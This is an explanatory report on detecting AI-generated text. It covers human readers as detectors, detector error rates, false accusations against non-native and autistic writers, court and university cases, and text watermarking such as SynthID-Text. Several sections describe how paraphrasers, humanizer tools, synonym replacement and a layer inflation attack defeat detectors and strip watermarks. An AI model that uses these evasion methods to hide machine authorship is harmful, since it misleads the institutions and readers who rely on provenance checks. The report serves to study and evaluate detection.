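A single accuracy figure can mislead even when it is true. If 2% of the texts in a test are machine-written, a program that labels every text human is 98% accurate but detects none of the machine-written ones. A buyer needs to know how often a detector flags human text, how often it misses machine text, and what kind of text it was tested on.

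### People as detectors

Most people are bad at recognising AI writing, but some people who often use language models are very good at it. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (2025), paid annotators to read 300 non-fiction articles, label each as human or AI, and explain why. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about one of the 300 articles. They did better than most of the detection software tested, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or disguised. The annotators noticed words common in AI writing, but also considered how formal, original and clear the articles were.

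Russell and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the conversation experiments by Jones and Bergen, in which judges who often used chatbots did no better than others. But the tasks were very different. Those judges saw a few short messages from a model playing a slangy young person, whereas Russell and colleagues' annotators had a whole article to read and their votes were pooled. The annotators also had experience writing with AI, which is more specific than experience using a chatbot.

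Hiring five careful readers for every text is far too expensive for a university or a review site. They would be better suited to disputed cases because, unlike a detector score of 0.97, they can give reasons that the writer can answer. General models can now explain their verdicts too, and Desai and colleagues found that different models largely cited the same evidence. However, this agreement does not show that the cited evidence led the models to their verdicts.

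### Paraphrasers and humanizers

AI-text detectors rely on a text's wording, so paraphrasing can remove the evidence they use while keeping the meaning. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this with DIPPER, a language model trained to paraphrase whole paragraphs. At a 1% false-positive rate, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. DetectGPT checks for a peak in the source model's probabilities, and it failed on most of the paraphrased text because a different model had chosen the words.

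RAID, a 2024 benchmark of more than six million AI-generated texts, included 11 kinds of alteration. It compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 5% because results at their default thresholds would not have been comparable. RAID found that at a threshold of 0.5, the open-source detector LLMDet flagged 96.0% of human texts, while Binoculars flagged none. *Who Writes What* (2025) follows the same method and reproduces this finding.

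Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one, StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, and Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages and missed few of the shorter ones.

Pangram's resistance came at least partly from training. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Pangram's researchers sorted humanizers into three tiers by how fluent their output was and studied how to detect that output. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* gives figures for the effect of adding humanized text to the training data.

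| Detector | AI text caught | Humanized AI text caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% |
| Pangram, before retraining | 100% | 73.1% |
| Pangram, after retraining | 100% | 93.7% |

Retraining helps against the kinds of humanizer in the training data, but whether it helps against new ones is disputed. Pangram says its current version catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents* (2026). But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), an August audit of academic abstracts, found that Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of humanized AI rewrites.

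Both results may be right. They come from different humanizers and possibly different versions of Pangram, and abstracts may be harder to classify because they are short, formal and alike. Epoch AI also found scientific writing the hardest to classify. But the gap between 1% and 96% is too wide to treat either figure as the general miss rate for humanized text. A journalist who tested Pangram on 2,154 samples was fairly impressed by how well it detected disguised AI text, but warned in Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* that its verdict should be only one element of an investigation.

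Humanizing a text is risky for the person who submits it, because the tool can alter factual details. Wang and colleagues checked whether the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in a document survived 11 commercial humanizers. Every tool changed or dropped at least one of these items in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the affected items were only sample phrases in quotation marks, but ten of the tools altered a number or a name in at least 20% of documents. A reader who checks the facts may therefore catch some humanized text that a detector misses, although people make factual mistakes too.

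Paraphrasing can also cause detectors to flag human writing as AI-generated. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applied the same alterations to human text, with thresholds set to keep false positives at 1%. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human documents, and another statistical detector flagged 20%. Someone who runs their own essay through a paraphraser to improve the English may therefore make it more likely to be flagged.

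### Short texts and mixed drafts

Short texts such as restaurant reviews and forum comments give a detector little evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of fewer than 50 words separately, and Originality.ai rejected some of them as too short to score. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre and usually missed few of the AI passages. GPTZero missed up to 20% of restaurant reviews by some models. It also missed 44% of Claude Opus 4's very short news items, but judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only nine of them.

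Mixed drafts raise a different problem, because it is not obvious whether a detector should label them human or AI. Desai and colleagues separate the ideas in a text, meaning what its author decided to say, from the prose. A person may write up a chatbot's argument in their own words, or have a chatbot polish their own argument, and in both cases the text is partly human and partly AI.

A detector that examines prose is correct to pass an essay that a human wrote using an AI's ideas, even if the teacher cares most about the argument. The strongest general models can sometimes identify where the ideas came from. For text with AI ideas and human prose, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time.

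An essay written by a person and polished by a model is even harder to classify. In some of the test sets that Desai and colleagues used, a human text counts as AI prose after any editing by a model, even if only about 2% of the words changed. Pangram labels a text as AI prose only if the editing exceeds a certain amount. The two definitions disagree on so many of these texts that Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on them.

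Detectors often flag human texts that a model has barely edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GPTZero flagged 65% of human texts and Pangram flagged 43% after "extremely minor" polishing by a small Llama model. Pangram says it has since trained its software to estimate how much editing a text contains, using 303 different editing requests. In the August 2026 audit, Pangram still flagged 64% of human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that the researchers had lightly edited with AI, and GPTZero flagged 38%.

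Those flags are correct if a school forbids any AI editing, but they are false positives against students who followed the rules if it permits help with grammar. In that audit, such students were far more likely to be flagged than someone who had generated the whole text and humanized it. Academic conferences face the same difficulty when they let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to generate them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of 50,156 peer reviews.

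### A limit on any detector

Detectors and humanizers will both improve, so it is natural to ask whether one side must eventually win. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human-written text is in the set and the probability that a machine-written text is. TV is 0 if people and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

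If a detector flags a share f of human texts, it can flag at most a share f + TV of machine texts, because the two shares can't differ by more than TV for any set of texts. Plotting this maximum against f, capped at 1, and taking the area under the line gives the formula.

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, hardly better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.875. The proof also shows that the share of AI text a detector catches can exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by at most the TV, which is more useful to a school than the AUROC. To catch 90% of AI essays while flagging 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89, which means human and machine writing must barely overlap.

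The formula doesn't specify how large TV is or whether it is growing or shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 produced text closer to the web pages they were trained on. To make TV feasible to estimate, they reduced the vocabulary to five groups of tokens, which discards nearly everything a reader would notice. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue text, while developers train chatbots further to be helpful and clear.

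Mitchell and colleagues suggested early on that this further training might keep machine text distinct. Pangram argues in *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) that a model remains a single author with its own habits, however capable it becomes. Results from 2026 mostly support both views. Plain AI text is easier to detect than it was in 2023. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models with such recognisable styles are not converging on human writing by default.

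Language models can write more like humans when asked to. The bound also applies to a model imitating a particular person or group. Epoch AI found higher miss rates for imitations, as one would expect if imitation reduces the total variation distance (TV). The figures cannot prove that it did, since a better detector might have caught the same passages.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that a detector may have more than one text to judge. If a habit of style appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's, and nothing else separates them, TV is 0.1 for a single post and the best guess about its author is right 55% of the time. A detector that counts how often the habit appears is right about 84% of the time after 100 independent posts, and about 98% after 400.

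If human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between them approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving it means collecting about four times as much text. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. In another, paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts still helped.

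This helps a platform that suspects an account with thousands of posts, but it helps much less with a single essay, for which no further samples may exist. A longer essay partly makes up for the lack of samples, but its sentences share a topic and the author's mood, so 40 of them carry less information than 40 separate texts. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that more are needed. A teacher could add the student's earlier essays, but pooling them assumes that one author wrote them all, which is false if the student used AI only for the last one.

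## False accusations against non-native English writers

A detector that rarely flags human writing on average may still often flag one group of writers. Most of the concern about people writing in a second language goes back to one small study. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven popular detectors in March 2023, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT and Originality.ai. They compared results on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, with results on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

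On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the eighth-graders' essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 were flagged by all seven.

Those 18 essays show that agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have unanimously flagged no more than about three essays. A teacher who checks a suspicious essay with a second detector could therefore easily get the same wrong result.

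Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to predictable wording. Many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which are easier to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

To test the explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT reword both sets of essays. When it made the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell below 12%, and only one essay now triggered all seven detectors. Simplifying the eighth-graders' vocabulary raised the rate for their essays from 5% to 57%. These results support the explanation, although ChatGPT may have changed more than the vocabulary. They also mean the detectors were more likely to clear a TOEFL essay after an AI model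 had edited it.

Liang and colleagues found the difference in perplexity in research abstracts as well as exam essays. They examined the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers allowed for the papers' review scores. The comparison measured only perplexity, so it gives no false positive rate.

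A gap between 61% and 5% is far too large to be chance, but language background may not explain all of it. The two groups also differed in age, task and topic. Exam candidates may rely on rehearsed phrases, while young pupils make spelling mistakes that a language model would rate as improbable. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Russian, suggests that the conditions in which people write may account for part of the gaps researchers have found between groups.

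### Whether the gap persists

The 61.3% figure describes detectors from early 2023, most of which relied on GPT-2, a model released in 2019. A 2026 review about medical students, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, gives a similar median false positive rate for non-native writers, 55.7% across six studies, compared with 3.2% for native writers. Those medians depend on which detectors the six studies tested, so they don't measure how often a university's current detector is wrong.

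*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three detectors on 72 journal abstracts published in 2021 or earlier. Half were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half by authors in countries where most people do not speak English. GPTZero classified every abstract as human-written. ZeroGPT did not classify 19% of the abstracts from English-speaking countries and 14% of the others as human-written. For a web service called DetectGPT, the figures were 28% and 36%. The differences between the two groups amount to two or three abstracts for each detector, and they point in opposite directions.

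The sample is too small to rule out a gap. GPTZero made no mistakes on 36 abstracts, but its actual false positive rate for either group could still be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence). Published abstracts are also a poor substitute for student essays, because editors have usually corrected them. Finally, the study grouped authors by workplace, which is an unreliable guide to their first language. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) make this criticism of another study that grouped authors the same way.

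*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 detectors on student essays, gives more reason to think that some gap remains. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, it found that essays by English learners were more likely to be labeled machine-written.

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four freely available detectors on about 8,000 school essays, half of them by English learners. All four did slightly worse on the learners' essays. Desklib, the best of them, appears to have recognised 77% of the learners' essays as human and 85% of the other pupils', though the paper defines its measure loosely. The other three had gaps of two to six percentage points. The choice of detector mattered much more, since two of the four recognised fewer than a quarter of the essays in either group as human. The three researchers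 work for the company that owns Grammarly, which has its own AI-text detector.

Some organisations that build detectors report no gap. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) cites two 2024 studies with large samples, which found that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. Hao co-wrote both studies and works for ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. ETS says its detectors are close to 100% accurate on GRE essays.

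Even if these results are correct, they may not apply to a university. ETS knows its essay questions in advance and has many genuine answers from native and non-native speakers, so it can train a detector on exactly the kind of writing it will have to judge. A lecturer who sets a new assignment each term has no such collection. The ETS work shows that the gap can be avoided, but a university would still have to check whether the detector it buys avoids it.

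Turnitin also ran its own test in response to Liang and colleagues. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the company found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Originality.ai ran its detectors on Pratama's abstracts and announced the results under the headline *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*. The peer-reviewed study had not included Originality.ai's product, so the headline wrongly suggests that the company's own test was peer-reviewed.

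A study of 160 student assignments found no false positives, according to Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, which does not report how many of the students were non-native speakers. Even if all of them were, the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.9%.

*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) is a case study of one second-language author whose manuscripts had repeatedly been flagged by AI detectors. The researchers built a simulated detector that looked for five signs of predictability, such as set phrases and a limited vocabulary. It flagged 62% of the manuscripts under one rule and 38% under another. The detector was a simulation, and the researchers chose an author whose work was already known to be flagged, so these percentages do not estimate how often real detectors are wrong. The study suggests that some false positives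 occur because academic English has many stock phrases, and a second-language writer who uses them carefully will sound predictable.

Much larger samples show that the risk depends strongly on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) examined 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none of the originals, Fast-DetectGPT 25%, and an old RoBERTa classifier 93%.

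The extreme rates partly reflect the method, which converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. The study also included no manuscripts by native speakers and no AI-written text, so it cannot measure a gap between native and non-native writers or show whether a detector with few false positives catches AI-written text. It does show that the false positive rate for non-native writers varies from detector to detector.

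The group most at risk may also differ between detectors and languages. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found that several trained detectors flagged formal prose by native English speakers more often than essays by learners of English. One flagged 70% of formal student essays by native speakers at its default threshold. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers are less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues found in English. A detector that relied on predictability could therefore wrongly flag non-native writers of Czech less often than native ones.

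Some detectors still seem to falsely flag non-native writers more often than native ones, but recent evidence does not support a false-positive rate anywhere near 61% for the best commercial detectors. There is still no independent test of current commercial detectors on a large collection of essays by non-native students, with a comparison group doing the same assignments.

### Why one threshold can be unfair

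Even a gap much smaller than the one in 2023 can make a flag much less reliable for one group. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays from each of two groups. In each group, AI wrote 200 of the essays, and the detector catches 90% of those. The false positive rate is 1% in Group A and 10% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written essays | 800 | 800 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 180 | 180 |
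| Human-written essays flagged | 8 | 80 |
| Share of flagged essays that are AI-written | 96% | 69% |

If the university punished every student whose essay the detector flagged, it would wrongly punish 88 people, 80 of them in Group B. This would be hard to see in the combined results, because 80% of all flagged essays are AI-written.

If fewer students cheat, a larger share of the flagged students are innocent. Do cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they put AI-generated text directly into their submissions. If AI wrote 12% of the essays in each group instead of 20%, the shares in the last row would fall to 92% and 55%, so almost half of the flagged students in Group B would be innocent.

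The university applies the same threshold to everyone, but human essays in Group B tend to score closer to AI essays, so more of them cross it. An honest student in Group B is ten times as likely to be flagged as one in Group A.

A higher threshold for Group B would reduce its false positives, but the detector would also miss more of the group's AI-written essays. Suppose that lowering the false positive rate to 1% cut the share of AI-written essays caught from 90% to 60%. A flag would then be about equally reliable in both groups (96% and 94%). However, students in Group B who submitted AI-written essays would go undetected four times as often, and students in Group A could fairly object to that.

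The university would also have to decide who belongs to Group B. Nationality is a poor guide to how someone writes, and students would have a reason to claim the background with the more lenient threshold. Treating people differently by origin might also break discrimination law. To set the thresholds, the university would need several hundred essays from each group, all known to have been written by people. Even if the detector flagged none of 300 such essays, the university could conclude only that the false positive rate was probably below 1%. The university would have to repeat these tests whenever the company updated the detector.

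Even if a detector had the same error rates for native and non-native writers, its flags would be less reliable for the group that used AI less. If it caught 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones in both groups, 96% of its flags would be correct in a group where AI wrote 20% of the essays, but only 83% in a group where AI wrote 5%. When AI use differs between groups, a university therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

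Smirnov argues that adjusting scores cannot solve the problem for detectors that judge human writing only by how typical its wording is. An adjustment applied to everyone can move false positives from one group to another or trade them for missed AI text, but it cannot make the groups' rates equal while catching the same share of AI text. Commercial detectors may use more information, which would help explain Pangram's low error rates in the audit by Jabarian and Imas. A detector that does so could reduce the unfairness without separate thresholds for each group.

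### Edited English and autistic writers

Students who worry about their English often have it corrected, which can change a detector's verdict. Smirnov found that light grammar correction raised the AI scores of non-native essays by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the increase for writing that was already fluent. Correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable. Editing lowered the false positive rate in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, but that editing enriched the vocabulary, which makes a text less predictable.

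Human editors can have the same effect. When Wordvice's editors revised the manuscripts that Park and colleagues studied, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 17% to 8%. The company told its editors not to let AI rewrite the text but allowed grammar-checking software. A writer who pays for editing therefore cannot know whether it will make a false accusation more or less likely.

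Polishing text with a chatbot is riskier. Du and Koga describe a study in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of people's original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of the letters after ChatGPT polished them. If the rules allow this help, these flags are false positives.

Detectors may flag non-native writers more often than native writers when a chatbot has polished their text, even if the detectors show no bias against their unaided writing. Pratama had two chatbots improve the readability of the 72 abstracts. GPTZero then labelled 25% of the non-native group's polished abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native group's, possibly because the chatbots changed more of the non-native authors' wording. The evidence is modest. GPTZero's average scores differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.036), but the other two detectors Pratama tested showed no significant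 difference, and a usual correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017.

Autistic people have also reported false accusations, and some attribute them to a formal or repetitive style. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the forums for autistic people and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

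The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to about four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The study used only OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2, so it is weak evidence about current products. The researchers also inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-written. Predictable wording did not explain the difference, because perplexity was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums.

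### What happened to accused students

Turnitin added an AI detector to its plagiarism software, then used by more than 16,000 academic institutions, in April 2023, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). Even a low error rate can affect many students at that scale. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported, and some of the accusations may not have involved a detector.

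Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin had put the detector's false positive rate at about 1%. According to Do, Vanderbilt had submitted around 75,000 papers the previous year, so that rate would have meant about 750 false flags. This estimate assumes that nearly all the papers were human-written, which was reasonable because most dated from before ChatGPT. Vanderbilt also mentioned the evidence about non-native speakers and the lack of information about how the detector classified papers. Several other American universities moved away from automated detection around that time.

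The Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. That October, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Some students waited months for the university to clear them. The university said the figures were substantially overstated, but acknowledged that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. That share is not the detector's false positive rate, because staff also refer students for other reasons, and a dismissal may mean only that there was too little evidence. The reported figures do not show whether non-native speakers faced more accusations.

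Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, sued the university in July 2025 after a history professor accused him of using AI for an essay. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. According to the law firm Steptoe, the university found a violation after a hearing and rejected Newby's appeal. It also ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newsday reported that the university had considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, while Newby, who is autistic, said its style reflected his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them.

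On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that the university's decision was "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to clear Newby's record, Newsday reported. The result is unusual because American courts have long been reluctant to overturn universities' academic integrity decisions, as Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes. Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies and some private institutions. Courts generally ask in such cases whether a decision was arbitrary or broke the institution's own rules. The ruling therefore concerns how Adelphi treated one student and sets no standard for a detector's accuracy. Because it came from a trial court, courts in other states need not follow it.

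Adelphi's case also shows a weakness in the common advice to keep detectors but treat a score as only one piece of evidence. The lawsuit described Turnitin as one factor in the university's decision. If the other factor is a teacher's feeling that the essay is too polished, the teacher may repeat the detector's mistake, since both respond to the same style.

According to Do, a score can justify a closer look but should never be enough for a finding of misconduct, and universities should publish the false positive rate they assume. Hao also opposes relying on a score alone, but argues against banning detectors, comparing it to banning cars because of accidents. Hao recommends that universities agree on common rules, compare take-home essays with supervised writing and, where possible, look at records of how the student wrote the text.

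Independent evidence can make accusations much more reliable. In Group B of the worked example, the detector flagged 180 AI-written essays and 80 human-written ones, so 69% of the accusations were correct. Suppose investigators then examine the flagged students' drafts and clear 90% of those who wrote their own essays, but also 20% of those who used AI. That leaves 144 AI-written essays and eight human-written ones, so 95% of the remaining accusations are correct.

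The second check has to be fair to the same students. Someone who writes an essay in one sitting may have no drafts to show. An interview about the essay can help an honest student prove that they understand it, but a non-native speaker may struggle to defend a written argument aloud in English, and an autistic student may find the interview itself difficult. Either student could fail for reasons unrelated to who wrote the essay.

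## Google's SynthID-Text and the watermarking of AI writing

An AI company uses a secret key to place a statistical pattern in its model's text, and a detector with the same key looks for the pattern. Text written without AI will match only by chance, whatever its style, so the detector avoids the main cause of false accusations against people who write in a second language. But the method covers only text from the companies that take part, and editing can gradually remove the pattern.

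### Green lists

When a language model draws the next token at random from its probabilities, the result often makes no difference to the reader. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Watermarks use the key to influence such choices.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple way to do this:

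1. Before the model chooses a token, the software turns the previous token into a seed for a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same two lists.
3. The software raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, and the model draws from the adjusted probabilities.

A stricter version forbids red tokens, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The softer rule barely changes the probability of a word that is almost certain, whichever list it is on.

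The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without the key would use about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds chance.

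Suppose a text has 200 words, each one token, and half the vocabulary is green. An unmarked text would have about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the text has 140, it is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, so its z-score is 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which in theory only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. If someone rewrites the text and leaves 112 green words, z falls to 1.7 and the detector no longer finds the mark.

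In tests on 200-token passages from a small open model, the average passage had 159.5 green tokens, and the detector found 98.4% of the marked passages. Most of the passages it missed were highly predictable, such as text the model had memorised.

The theoretical false positive rate assumes that each token is an independent draw, but people repeat phrases when they write. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article about Barack Obama gains a green token every time his full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. Even so, a company should check its threshold on human writing. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test's false positive rate on 500 texts was consistently higher than predicted.

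### A tournament between words

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, developed SynthID-Text, the first text watermark in a large consumer product. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a series of scores, each 0 or 1, with one score for each round of a knockout tournament.
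3. The software draws the competitors from the model's own probabilities. A three-round tournament has eight places, and a likely word can fill several of them.
4. The software pairs the competitors at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score goes through, and chance settles ties. The second scores decide the second round, and so on until one token wins and joins the text.

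Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion entries, but software can calculate each token's chance of winning without playing the matches.

To detect the mark, the software recreates the scores and takes their average:

Score = (1/mT) × the sum of gₗ(xₜ, rₜ) over all T tokens and m rounds

Here gₗ(xₜ, rₜ) is the 0 or 1 that token xₜ receives in round l from the seed rₜ. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher because high-scoring tokens tend to win.

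Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each, and the software draws two competitors for a one-round tournament. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and the match changes nothing. Otherwise the word with the higher score wins. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 75%. After different preceding words, the key is just as likely to give "grey" the higher score, so neither word becomes more common overall.

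The winner's expected score is 1/2 + d/4, where d is the chance that the two competitors differ. For "overcast" and "grey", d is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. If the model were 99% sure of one word, d would be about 0.02 and the expected score only 0.505. With a single round, the average score would reach four standard deviations above chance after about 256 choices with d at 0.5, but only after about 163,000 with d at 0.02.

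Extra rounds reduce both numbers, but predictable text still carries little signal. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so watermarking can't influence the choice of word. Short texts are also difficult because they contain few word choices.

Later rounds also add less signal than early ones, because each round uses up some of the available choice. A plain average gives every round equal weight, so rounds with no signal dilute the rest. If ten rounds carried the whole signal, adding 30 empty ones would halve the number of standard deviations by which a marked text exceeded chance. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that the plain average has this weakness in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They report an attack that uses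 it to break SynthID-Text completely.

Google has not disclosed how its deployed detector is set up, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on Gemini, its chatbot. A company can also use a weighted average that counts later rounds less. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes this as SynthID-Text's own method for dealing with the fading signal.

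### The effect on quality and speed

Before adopting the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a test with 3,000 questions, human raters had no significant preference for either model's answers. Dathathri and colleagues also measured the delay from watermarking on Google's open model Gemma 7B, where the time per token rose from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

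Few users would give a thumbs-down for a mistake they hadn't noticed, such as a subtle bug in a program. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, therefore tested prose and code separately, using Google's published software on two open models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than a change of random seed. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, while detection was barely better than guessing. A three-point drop would matter to a programmer, but a drop in one model out of two is weak evidence of a general problem.

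Watermarking with a fixed key also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, because it biases word choice the same way each time. This effect shows only when several responses are compared. A repeated bias within a single response could also trap the model in a loop, so SynthID-Text limits this by switching the watermark off when the same four-token context comes up again.

### Removing the mark

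In SynthID-Text, a token's scores depend on that token and the four before it, so replacing one word can change the scores of five tokens. If 10% of the words are replaced at random, about 59% of the five-word runs survive (0.9⁵), and if 25% are replaced, about 24% survive. The green-list scheme uses pairs of words, and 81% of those would survive 10% replacement and 56% would survive 25%.

OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, also quickly becomes harder to detect as synonyms replace the original words. Fan (2026) reports OpenAI's results for 400-token texts in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, which includes an interview with textGrain's first author. The detector found the watermark in 92% of the texts before editing, 66% after synonyms had replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they had replaced 25%.

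Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text against several kinds of change in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*. They used a small open model, with 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens each.

| Change | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms, target of 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
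| Synonyms, target of 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Paraphrase that also changed word order | 89.5% | 23% |
| Ten times as much unmarked text added | 99.5% | 53% |

The middle column alone overstates the watermark's durability, because Han and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test by F1, a measure that combines the share of marked texts found with the share of flags that are correct. In a sample that is half marked, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, so the 0.79 for the diluted texts is poor. No school could use a detector that flagged 23% of unmarked essays, let alone 53%.

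The synonym results are also surprisingly good compared with OpenAI's, perhaps partly because of the replacement procedure. It hid a word and had a language model fill the gap with the most likely candidate, which could be the original word, so fewer words may have changed than the reported percentages.

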